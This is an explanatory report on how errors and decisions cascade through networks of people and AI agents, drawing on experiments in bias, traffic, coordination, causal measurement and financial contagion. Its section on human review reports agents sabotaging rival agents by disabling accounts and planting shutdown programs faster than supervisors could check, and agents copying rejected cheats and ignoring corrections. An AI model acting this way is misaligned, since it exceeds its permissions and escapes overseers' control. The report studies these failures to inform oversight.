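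## What changes when people and AI agents share a network

In Kohli's simulation, nobody in the market could learn to expect the wealth managers' selling. In real networks, people and AI agents react to one another. Adding people can slow a cascade, speed it up or shift the harm to someone else, depending largely on what they do. For example, a clerk who types the wrong delivery date is the source of an error, a sales manager who repeats it to a dealer is a relay, and a colleague who has to approve the date before anyone uses it is a check.

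As sources of decisions that spread, people and AI agents differ most in speed and variety. An agent can send the wrong date to a thousand customers in the time a clerk takes to mistype it once. Copies of one model also often make the same mistake, whereas a thousand clerks make different ones. A clerk who gets an angry phone call will probably remember it next week, but an agent may start its next task with no record of the last. Clerks do lose concentration late in the day, though.

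People pass information on more slowly than agents because their attention is limited. They read only some of their messages and repeat even fewer, while agents, as Anthropic points out, can take in large amounts of information at once and work for longer. But people carry their beliefs from one job to the next, whereas an agent often loses a claim when its conversation ends unless it has saved the claim in a file. People also differ more in what they repeat than agents do.

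A person who checks others' work is slow and gets tired, but may remember that a particular supplier always puts the day first in dates. A second reviewer may also notice what the first one missed, but this is less likely if both are copies of the same model.

### How a slight bias grew between people and an AI model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI model and back to people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

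The network amplified the bias because people's answers were unreliable, with only 63 per cent correct. When people's answers can't be predicted from the faces, a network is most accurate if it always chooses the more common answer. If the answers were random but 53 per cent were "sad", always choosing "sad" would be right 53 per cent of the time, and no other strategy would do better. Training the network on artificial labels confirmed this.

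| What the network learned from | "Sad" in the training labels | "Sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 3% changed | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels | 53% | 100% |

A new group of people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before this, they had answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time. By the last part of the experiment, 61 per cent of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

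The network increased the bias about fivefold, from 3 percentage points to 15, and the new group of people adopted roughly three quarters of that, or 11 points. Training another network on the new group's answers might increase the bias further, but the experiment covered only one cycle.

In a second task, people adopted much less of the bias. They estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Their estimates rose by about 2 points after 30 rounds, and by about 5 in a follow-up with five times as many rounds. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People therefore pass on an AI system's accuracy as well as its bias, to a degree that varies with the task.

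Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager.

In the face task, the first group worked alone and corrected themselves, with their bias falling from nearly 7 points in the first quarter of the task to about 2 points afterwards. The network's answers seem to have prevented this correction in people who worked with it. The answers may also have had a lasting effect, in which case fixing the network would not immediately fix these people's judgement.

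### When people take the road that AI agents avoid

Differences between people can protect a group when success depends on members making different choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with a game in which players repeatedly choose between two identical roads. If n of N players take a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. Everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the players split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road.

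Trips averaged 64 minutes when groups of 50 agents, running on a small GPT-5.4 model, got a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents saw their own slow trips every day, but none of the ten groups stopped crowding onto one road in 100 rounds.

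Twelve groups of 20 people, including some that received the same tip and warning, stayed close to an even split between the two roads. In 24 groups that mixed people and agents, the split became more uneven as the share of agents rose, and people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

These figures are close to the 80 and 40 minutes that the formula gives if all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other. If the people had joined the agents, everyone would have needed 100 minutes, so by looking after themselves the people also shortened the agents' trips. The group's average was about 71 minutes, well below the 95 minutes in groups of 20 warned agents, but nearly all of the remaining delay fell on the agents. In a real city, it would fall on the people whose agents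 had chosen the road.

The people couldn't have removed the rest of the congestion however well they played. An even split needs ten travellers on each road, so once more than half of the group are agents that all choose the same road, there are too few people to balance them.

Giving agents different information can also make their choices somewhat more varied. When Ezaki and colleagues warned only five of 20 agents and gave the rest the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned none. Agents from two other model families reacted to the warning in the same direction but did not settle on one road.

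Variety among people may also help explain why they herded less than most AI models in the music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. But the share of people in a group does not always predict its behaviour well. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied how mixed groups agree on shared conventions and found that the outcome did not change steadily as the share of agents rose. This may be partly because the outcome also depends on who occupies which position in the network. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) proposes testing this by replacing a person with an AI agent at the same position and leaving everything else unchanged.

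### Three slightly random bots in a human group

In the road game, people brought variety to a group of similar agents. Shirado and Christakis (2017) did the reverse in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, using simple programs, or bots, to add variety to groups of people. Their experiment had 4,000 participants in 230 networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two neighbours had the same colour, and participants earned more if it succeeded sooner.

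Groups often get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. If a player's neighbours are green, orange and purple, any colour she chooses will clash with one of them. The clash ends only if a neighbour changes colour, but that neighbour may have no clash-free colour either. Someone then has to make a choice that looks worse at first so that the others can change their colours.

In some groups, Shirado and Christakis replaced three people with bots that usually picked the colour with the fewest clashes. When the bots had the most contacts and picked a colour at random 10 per cent of the time, 17 of 20 groups succeeded, and the median time was 103 seconds. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups succeeded, and the median time was 232 seconds.

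Bots that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes but made the remaining ones last longer, because people near them also experimented less. Bots that chose at random 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. With 10 per cent randomness, the benefit cascaded to links between people who had no contact with a bot. The benefit also appeared in a further experiment where participants knew about the bots.

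Shirado and Christakis tried nine combinations of randomness and position, and only this one clearly beat the human groups. Each combination was tested in only 20 games, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The right amount of randomness also depends on the task. For example, it would not be useful for a purchasing agent to pick one delivery date in ten at random.

In a later study of 1,024 people, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used bots to influence whom people had as partners (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*). Players could contribute to a common good or keep their money. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but here it rose from 60 to 79 per cent. Bots can thus help people cooperate by influencing who is connected to whom, as well as through their own choices.

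### One steady car among human drivers

A stop-and-go wave on a motorway is a cascade that spreads through human drivers. One driver brakes, the next reacts a little late and brakes harder, and further back the traffic stops. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a ring road 260 metres long. Waves appeared every time, even though no car changed lanes and nothing blocked the road.

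The researchers then let a computer control the speed of one car. The car drove at close to the average speed of the traffic, so a gap opened when the car ahead sped up and closed when that car slowed. This gap absorbed the braking that a human driver would have passed on. The next table compares traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period of control, when either the computer or a trained driver held a steady speed.

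| Measure | Computer: before | Computer: after | Trained driver: before | Trained driver: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 1.19 |
| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 | 14.1 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 | 0.12 | 9.50 | 2.27 |

The trained driver also weakened the wave, so much of the benefit came from how the car was driven, not from automation itself. A computer has the advantage of not getting distracted, but it still needs the right target speed. When the researchers raised the computer's target speed slightly above the traffic's average, the car caught up with the one ahead and had to slow down, and the wave returned. It also returned when a human driver took over again.

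Control is easier on the ring than it would be on a motorway, because the drivers behind the controlled car are also the drivers ahead of it, so the car meets the same wave repeatedly. On a motorway, a wave passes the controlled car once and then reaches new drivers, who can make it grow again. The researchers also told the other drivers to close any gap, which probably made the waves stronger.

In November 2022, a larger team that included several of the same researchers tried the idea with 100 partly automated cars on the I-24 motorway near Nashville. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in earlier simulations, a controller trained on data from this road cut fuel use by over 15 per cent in traffic with large waves.

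The road trial gave weaker results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that the waves did not disappear. The team had expected this because it controlled so few of the cars on the road. Drivers also had to switch the system on. It was active 38 per cent of the time one day and 78 per cent the next, and the increase came partly from drivers becoming more comfortable with it. One wave weakened as two cars with the system active passed through it, grew as four inactive cars passed through, and weakened again when more active cars arrived. This fits the theory, but Lee and colleagues call it an anecdote.

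Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of a single car in the same trial. The variance of speeds was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the waves reappeared after about 600 metres. This comparison can't rule out that the wave was fading anyway. But if that distance is typical, a lane would need an active car at least every 600 metres, or the human drivers in between would rebuild the wave.

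### The argument that human review stops cascades

Many organisations plan to control their AI agents by having a person review the agents' work. A reviewer can stop an error from spreading only if she sees it, judges it independently of the AI, and acts before others use it.

Reviewers can stop a cascade from growing without catching every error. In the full mesh of five agents described in the section on contagion, the reproduction number was 1.6. If reviewers block a share s of all adoptions, it falls to 1.6 × (1 − s), which is below 1 once s exceeds 37.5 per cent. Suppose reviewers see 80 per cent of errors, recognise 70 per cent of those they see, and act in time on 70 per cent of those they recognise. They then block 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 39 per cent, which is just enough. If they see only half of the errors, they block about 25 per cent, the reproduction number is 1.2, and the cascade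 can grow.

This calculation assumes that every error is equally likely to get past a reviewer. But a misleading date format might fool every reviewer, and review would then not stop that error, however well it worked on average.

People can miss an AI agent's error because agents can produce far more work than one person can read. In one of Anthropic's tests, 80 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 spent 12 hours building a computer game and proposed 980 changes to the code. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each change could check 72 of them in that time, or about 7 per cent. Spot checks at this rate would reveal a common mistake but would probably miss a rare one, which can be enough to start a cascade. Reviewers can also be hardest to reach when agents most need them, as Waymo's remote assistants were during the San Francisco blackout.

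Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In the face experiment, people changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. The label "AI" explained much of the gap. People changed their answer in 32 per cent of disagreements with human answers labelled as an AI's, and in 17 per cent of disagreements with the AI's answers labelled as a person's.

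People had some reason to follow the network, since it was right 66 per cent of the time and they were right 63 per cent of the time. But the network's mistakes were biased in one direction, and people learned the same bias. This is a problem for review, because a reviewer who has picked up an AI's bias will tend to miss the errors it makes most often.

Asking reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's may not be enough to prevent bias. The participants did this, and their first answers still became more biased. Reviewers also cannot be relied on to notice the problem. In the dot task, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally.

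Language models may add to the difficulty by flattering the people they work with. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers increased people's trust in and dependence on AI systems.

These results count against assuming that a reviewer is independent, but they don't show that review is useless. People kept their own answer in two thirds of their disagreements with the network. The tasks also required quick impressions of faces and dots, with nothing to look up. By contrast, a reviewer checking a delivery date can phone the supplier, and the supplier's answer doesn't depend on the AI's output.

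**Acting before the error spreads.** Anthropic warns that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. In another of its tests, three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew of the others. They soon sabotaged one another by disabling accounts and planting programs that shut down their rivals' work. Some later agreed on a truce, cleaned up and asked for a person to step in. With the newer models, most of the conflicts that ended did so within two hours, so a supervisor who checked every two hours would often have missed the whole conflict.

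An organisation can avoid this race by making each piece of work wait for approval. But reviewing the 980 proposed changes at ten minutes each would take one reviewer 163 hours, about four working weeks. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait, but approving changes faster brings back the risk of missing errors.

Waiting can also do harm. The trading firms that paused for human checks during the flash crash protected themselves but left fewer buyers for investors who were still selling.

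A reviewer who catches an error in time still needs the other agents to accept the correction. Many agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, and agents in the AI Village ignored people's corrections about the mailing list. A reviewer who can delete the wrong entry is more likely to stop the cascade than one who can only object.

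## How to measure one agent's effect on the whole

Deleting a wrong delivery date may save a factory a week of work, or it may change nothing because someone else would have made the same mistake. The effect of an act is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

effect = average outcome with the act − average outcome without it

The outcome can be any number that describes the whole, such as how many firms get their parts late. Everyone else has to be free to respond in both cases. *MACIE* (2025), for example, sets one agent's actions and lets the other agents and the environment react as they normally would.

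The formula uses averages because chance plays a large part in cascades. Suppose a wave of early orders delays 500 firms in 10 per cent of runs with the purchasing agent's rush order and in 8 per cent of runs without it. In all other runs, every firm gets its parts on time. The averages are 50 and 40 delayed firms, so the order's effect is 10 firms. Because these cascades are rare but large, measuring the effect precisely takes many runs. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error would be about ±40 firms, and even with 10,000 it would be about ±4.

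*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this idea to a recorded run of an AI agent. It changes one step, has the agent redo every later decision, and repeats this many times. It also reruns the agent from that step without the change. If the outcome varies just as much in these reruns, the change had no detectable effect.

### What the comparison has to specify

"Without the act" could mean that the purchasing agent ordered nothing, that it ordered a week later, or that a clerk did its job, and each comparison gives a different effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises a related problem with experiments that change one detail of a prompt, such as a person's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. A harmless rewording can also change the answer, so the detail matters only if changing it has a larger effect than the rewording does. Researchers could likewise test one message's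 influence in a group chat by comparing what happens when they delete it with what happens when they replace it with an irrelevant one.

The measured effect also depends on what can change in the rerun. *EDGE* (2026) corrected an agent's error but replayed all the original replies from the agent's tools, which isolates the error's direct effect on the agent's later reasoning. In the bicycle maker's case, such a rerun would correct the date but still replay the booking service's refusals, so it would miss the overload that the error had caused.

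Individual effects need not add up to the total. If either of two early orders would have been enough to start a rush, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. If the rush needed both, removing either one prevents it, so each has an effect equal to the whole rush.

An average can hide a change, because a group split evenly between two opposite extremes has the same average opinion as one in which everyone is neutral. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), which simulated rival campaigns among 30 AI agents, found that a shift in the average opinion and a loss of variety in opinions are separate effects. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole spread of outcomes.

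### Four methods and what they miss

In a deployed ecosystem, events happen only once, so the other half of the comparison has to come from somewhere else.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmless tracer | A claim that has no other source | Influence that does not repeat the claim |
| Run parallel copies of a population | Agents and surroundings that researchers can copy | People and live services |
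| Measure single agents and simulate the rest | Access to each kind of agent and a map of the links | Anything the tests left out |
| Estimate from logs | Complete records with accurate times | Common causes that look like influence |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how a made-up disease served as a tracer on the real internet. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team published two blog posts and two papers about bixonimania, an eye disease they had invented. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were treating the disease as real, and some scientists later cited the papers.

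A tracer is useful because we know what would happen without the seed, since nobody can pass on a claim that doesn't exist. This holds for chatbots that brought up bixonimania when someone asked about discoloured eyelids. It is less certain when people asked about bixonimania by name, because a chatbot might treat any invented disease as real. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots about a second invented disease that nobody had published.

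Tracers are hard to follow if the wording changes. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five agents in a row. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim was 75 per cent after the first agent and 63 per cent after the fifth.

Influence may also leave no trace in the text. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), researchers showed agents a few real comments from the social network Threads and compared their judgements with those in matching runs without the comments. The comments shifted the judgements of the agents that saw them, and a mirrored set shifted them the other way. Yet the agents almost never restated the comments' claims, so neither a tracer nor a search of the transcripts would have revealed the influence.

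A tracer can also do harm. The OECD's database of AI incidents now has an entry on the invented disease, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). A meaningless code word like the one Xie and colleagues used is safer because nobody can act on it, but for the same reason it may not spread the way a real claim would.

Researchers can start several parallel copies of a population from the same state and add the agent's act to half of them. The worlds in the music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues were parallel copies, but the researchers added no act to any of them. The differences between the worlds show how strongly outcomes depend on chance events in each world's history, but not how much any one agent contributed.

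Researchers need to run copies of the population without the act, because a population can change by itself. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, opinions drifted even without a campaign, in a direction that depended on the topic. Comparing opinions only before and after a campaign would have counted this drift as part of the campaign's effect. Researchers also have to check that the act took place. In that study, the AI agents running the campaigns sometimes declined to argue for their assigned side when it conflicted strongly with the evidence.

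Nobody can copy a real market or make people forget the first run. Even a copy of the bicycle maker's purchasing agent would need a simulated web shop, or it would place a second real order. The measured effect then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

**Single agents and simulation.** Researchers can also measure how one agent responds to others and calculate what a network of such agents would do, as Baumann and Starnini did with social media posts. Yu and colleagues used a similar approach for errors in teams. In one check, they altered an agent's input and divided the resulting change in its output by the change in the input. An agent with a ratio above 1 amplifies changes. Across ten subject areas, the method's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual results, but their accuracy about the size of the errors varied more. The method is therefore better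 at ranking teams by risk than at predicting how large their errors will be.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) measures one agent's direct effect on another by deleting the first agent's message from the second's prompt and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers with and without it. A score of zero means the message made no difference. In one population, six agents settled on one label and four on another. The average score was 0.24 between agents with the same label and zero between agents with different labels. A score above zero doesn't show that an agent adopted the other's answer, since the message may have moved it away from that answer.

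### Estimating influence from logs

Logs are often the only evidence after a real incident. The usual model for them is the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected number of events per unit of time is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ (mu) is the background rate of events with outside causes, and the sum runs over all earlier events. The function φ (phi) gives the extra rate at time t due to an event at time tᵢ, and it usually shrinks as time passes. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, which is the reproduction number of the events in the log. It is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

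Suppose outside news prompts 20 early orders an hour and n is 0.8. Each of these orders triggers 0.8 more on average, those trigger 0.64, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − n) = 5 orders for each one that news prompted. The market receives 100 orders an hour, and 80 per cent of them are reactions to other orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found a ratio of about 0.80 in market data from CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades.

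*HawkesLLM* (2026) estimates the effect of individual agents using a version with a separate φ for each link. If each act by agent A triggers an average of 0.5 acts by B, and each act by B triggers an average of 0.4 acts by A, then one act by A leads to 0.875 further acts in total, on average.

All these estimates depend on timing. If B tends to act soon after A, the model attributes B's actions to A's influence, although both may be reacting to the same news. The section "Correlated behaviour, when agents act alike without influencing each other" explains why records alone can seldom distinguish the two. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of replies on Moltbook, uses the idea that recent activity prompts further activity but does not claim that a Hawkes process generated the data.

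### Did markets become more self-driven?

A long dispute about the E-mini shows how much the branching ratio depends on the assumptions behind it. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) analysed price changes from 1998 to 2010. They concluded that outside information accounted for 70 per cent of the changes in 1998 but less than 30 per cent from 2007 on, and they linked the rise in self-driven changes to automated trading. They fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so that the background rate would stay roughly constant, and assumed that each event's influence fades quickly.

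Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, let each event's influence fade much more slowly and fitted the model to two-month periods. They found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend. To explain the difference, they simulated markets in which the ratio was always exactly 1 and only the speed of reactions increased over the years. When they analysed the simulated data with short windows and quickly fading influence, they got a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, much as Filimonov and Sornette had. In the slower market of 1998, much of the reaction to an event came more than half an hour later, so a 30-minute window missed it.

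Filimonov and Sornette (2013) showed in their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, that long periods have the opposite problem. They simulated events that never triggered one another but were more frequent at some times than at others. A model with a constant background rate counted the busy periods as chain reactions and gave a ratio close to 1 instead of the true value of 0. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but activity also changes from one day to the next.

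Each side showed that the other's method can give the same result on data where that result is false. Both agree that fast reactions became more important, since Hardiman and colleagues accept that self-excitation within half an hour increased. It is still unclear whether this increase added to total self-excitation or only reflects faster versions of reactions that had always happened. The recent figure of 0.80 does not settle this, because in the model that produced it, an event's influence fades within a fraction of a millisecond.

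*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives another reason to distrust an estimated ratio just below 1. In its simulations, the true ratio was 0.65, well below the tipping point, except during a short episode when it was 1.35 and activity grew exponentially. A model that assumed a constant ratio typically estimated 0.96, as if the system were always just below the tipping point. An operator who relied on that estimate would miss the one period when intervention was urgent.

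Sornette's own method searches for such episodes and tests whether a surge of outside events would explain them better. In simulations with only an outside surge, it raised false alarms less than 1 per cent of the time. Applied to the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea, it showed that transmission had collapsed by 28 May, two weeks before a standard indicator fell below 1. But the method can misclassify an outside surge as a chain reaction if it uses the wrong value for how long each event's influence lasts.

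### DebtRank, an index of one member's impact

When researchers know who is exposed to whom, they can calculate an agent's effect without waiting for it to fail. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced an index that estimates the share of a financial network's economic value that one institution's failure would affect, not counting the institution itself.

The impact of bank i on its creditor j is

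Wᵢⱼ = min(1, j's loan to i / j's buffer)

A bank that loses half its buffer passes on half of this impact, even though it can still pay its debts. The index takes the fraction of the buffer each bank loses, weights it by the bank's share of the network's total value, and adds up the results.

In the following example, bank A fails and its creditors recover nothing.

| Bank | Share of total value | Buffer | Has lent | Share of buffer lost |
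|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 4 | 2 to A | 50% |
| C | 40% | 5 | 1 to A, 2 to B | 40% |
| D | 30% | 6 | 3 to C | 10% |

When A fails, B loses the 2 it lent to A, which is half its buffer, and C loses 1, a fifth of its buffer. B's loss then halves the value of C's loan to B, which costs C another 1. C's first loss lowers the value of D's loan to C by a fifth, or 0.6. A's DebtRank is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.29. A has only 10 per cent of the total value, but its failure affects another 29 per cent even though no other bank fails.

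D loses so little because each bank passes on distress only once. This rule stops a loss from going round a circle of loans forever, but it also means that C never passes on its second loss. A later paper with the same main title, *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015), removed this limit. Without it, D loses 20 per cent and the index rises to 0.32. For 183 European banks, the new version gave total losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original's.

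Both versions assume that a loan loses value in proportion to how much of its buffer the borrower has lost. This may exaggerate the damage, since a creditor who can wait loses nothing if the borrower eventually pays in full.

Battiston and colleagues applied the DebtRank index to the 22 largest recipients of emergency loans from the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis. The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many of the institutions could each affect more than 70 per cent of the network's value. The correlation between an institution's size and its DebtRank was always below 0.4, so size would have been a poor guide to which institutions were most dangerous.

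However, the loans between these institutions were confidential. Battiston and colleagues instead used the institutions' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007, and adjusted the impacts as the institutions' market values fell. The rise in DebtRank therefore reflects shrinking buffers in a network whose true links were unknown. Bardoscia and colleagues knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they generated 100 networks that matched those totals. In these networks, the banks that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable to damage from others.

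DebtRank can also miss failures that are dangerous only in combination. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) found that the DebtRank of two simultaneous failures never exceeded the sum of their separate values. But if two suppliers can replace each other, losing both stops production even though losing either one does little harm. Anyone who adapted DebtRank to AI agents that share backup services would also need to test joint failures.

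### The argument for testing agents one by one

Testing agents individually is cheaper than testing whole populations, and there is a reasonable argument that it is enough:

1. A population does nothing beyond what its members do.
2. An agent that gets the same input responds in the same way in a test and in a population.
3. Tests can cover the inputs that the agent will get in use.
4. If every agent responds acceptably to all of these inputs, the population will behave acceptably too.

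There is little to object to in the claim about populations. Even the flash crash consisted entirely of individual trades.

AI agents are more likely than people to respond the same way in a test as they do outside it, because people may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. A language model given the same prompt answers with the same probabilities in both settings, unless its maker has updated it in between. But the prompt includes everything in the agent's memory, so the test has to include that too.

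Testing an agent on the full range of inputs it could receive is much harder, because those inputs depend on what the other agents do. Vaid's agents rarely cheated after seeing only honest work but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They would have seemed fairly honest in a test that never showed them a teammate's cheat.

Even if perfect tests show that each agent behaves acceptably, the population may not. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' study responded sensibly to evidence that a server was working again, but together they overloaded it. Whether their choices were harmful depended on the server's capacity and on how many agents made the same choice, neither of which is a property of a single agent.

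Single-agent tests can be enough to predict what a population will do, as long as they include everything the agents respond to and someone combines the results with a map of the links. Baumann and Starnini's single-agent measurements predicted cascades well when the predictions accounted for each agent's number of contacts, but failed when the predictions used the response measured in one large group for every agent. A finding that an agent is safe therefore applies to the network considered, and the same agent may be dangerous in another.

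The number of queries this kind of testing needs grows quickly. Baumann and Starnini's two million queries per post covered only two numbers for one small model. If the agents could also have any of ten different memories, the same design would need 20 million. Researchers would still have to run some complete populations to check whether the tests had missed something. They also can't query a rival company's agents or the people in the network at will.

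### Records that deployed ecosystems lack

To trace a real cascade, investigators need to know who acted, what each agent based its decision on and who could see the result. The bicycle maker has a log of its own agent's mistake, but another company owns the log of the rival buyer who copied the rush order. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that failures can emerge between organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. They also list standards for agent identity as part of the infrastructure that is missing.

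Without stable identities, one company's agents can look like many independent participants. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a seller controls a group of agents that bid and comment in an online auction, and a buyer concludes that demand is strong. Similarly, a cautious buyer who waits for three competitors to order could be counting three accounts with one owner. An identity record would need to show at least who is responsible for an agent, and it would be more useful if it also named the model. It would also need rules for deciding whether an updated agent is still the same agent.

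A permanent identifier reduces privacy because it lets different services link an agent's searches, purchases and messages into a profile of its owner. An agent could use a different name for each service, but then nobody could follow a cascade from one service to the next. A trusted body could hold the key that connects the names, though its database would be an attractive target for thieves and governments.

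A **provenance record** shows where a claim came from and who changed it. Ordinary logs are a poor substitute. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method in that study identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent. A later study found that accuracy improved by up to 76 per cent when the method had the full record of a run instead of only the agents' outputs.

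*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes passing each claim along with information about where it came from. Li and colleagues propose keeping a separate record of what an agent treats as true, the evidence for it, and each change to it. With such a record, a dealer who heard the same delivery date from the scheduler and the sales manager could see that both had taken it from the supply log.

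The same record could reveal a firm's suppliers or the contents of a private message. A coded reference could show that two claims have the same origin without revealing it, but readers could then no longer check the evidence. Li and colleagues list false alarms, the difficulty of running at scale, and ethical misuse among the problems their proposal still has to solve. For example, a detailed record of what changed someone's mind could help others manipulate that person.

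**Links and shared data.** A map of links would show which agents read each other's output, use the same services or owe each other money. It would also expose business relationships and show an attacker which hub to target. Both DebtRank studies had to use substitutes for the real network because of bank confidentiality, and researchers who study AI agents across companies often lack even the totals that Bardoscia and colleagues had. Many of these links are also unplanned, so the companies may not know about them.

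Totals are easier to share than individual records, and Kohli's index of selling pressure doesn't require any client's records. Such an index can show that many agents are acting together, but it can't show who started the selling or whether the agents influenced one another. As a compromise, companies could share totals routinely, keep detailed records for a limited time, and open those records to an independent investigator only after a serious failure.

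## How the size of a cascade can be limited

If each wrong delivery date leads to fewer than one further wrong date on average, the error dies out. The average size of the cascade follows from the same sum as the chains of early orders in the previous section. If R is the reproduction number and T the average number of cases, counting the seed, then

T = 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

One seed leads to an average of 2 cases at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade might not stop until it runs out of agents to reach.

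Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents five cases per seed, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents a third of a case. Measurement errors also matter more when R is close to 1. If an estimate of 0.9 could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the true average could be from 7 to 20 cases per seed.

### What an R below 1 guarantees

If s errors start each month and every case costs h, the expected damage is sh/(1 − R). With 20 errors a month, $100 per case and R = 0.8, that comes to $10,000. A company could keep R below 1 and accept the remaining damage as a known cost of doing business, but this rule depends on several assumptions, none of which can be relied on.

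The expected damage is an average, and a few very large cascades can make up much of it. If R is 0.9 and the number of further cases that each case causes follows a Poisson distribution, the average cascade has 10 cases. About 41 per cent of cascades never spread beyond the seed, but roughly 1 in 57 reaches at least 100 cases, and these large cascades contain about a third of all cases. At R = 0.5, cascades of that size practically never happen. Hubs make cascade sizes vary more. If one agent in ten passes the error to nine others and the rest pass it to nobody, R is still 0.9 and the average is still 10 cases, but the standard deviation rises from 30 cases to 85.

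The formula also gives the same average cascade size for every seed. In the two-way star of five agents, R was 0.8, which gives an average of 5 adoptions. But when worked out for each seed, the average is 7.2 for an error that starts at the hub and 3.9 for one that starts at a worker. In a one-way chain, the growth condition gives an R of 0, although an error at the start can reach every agent.

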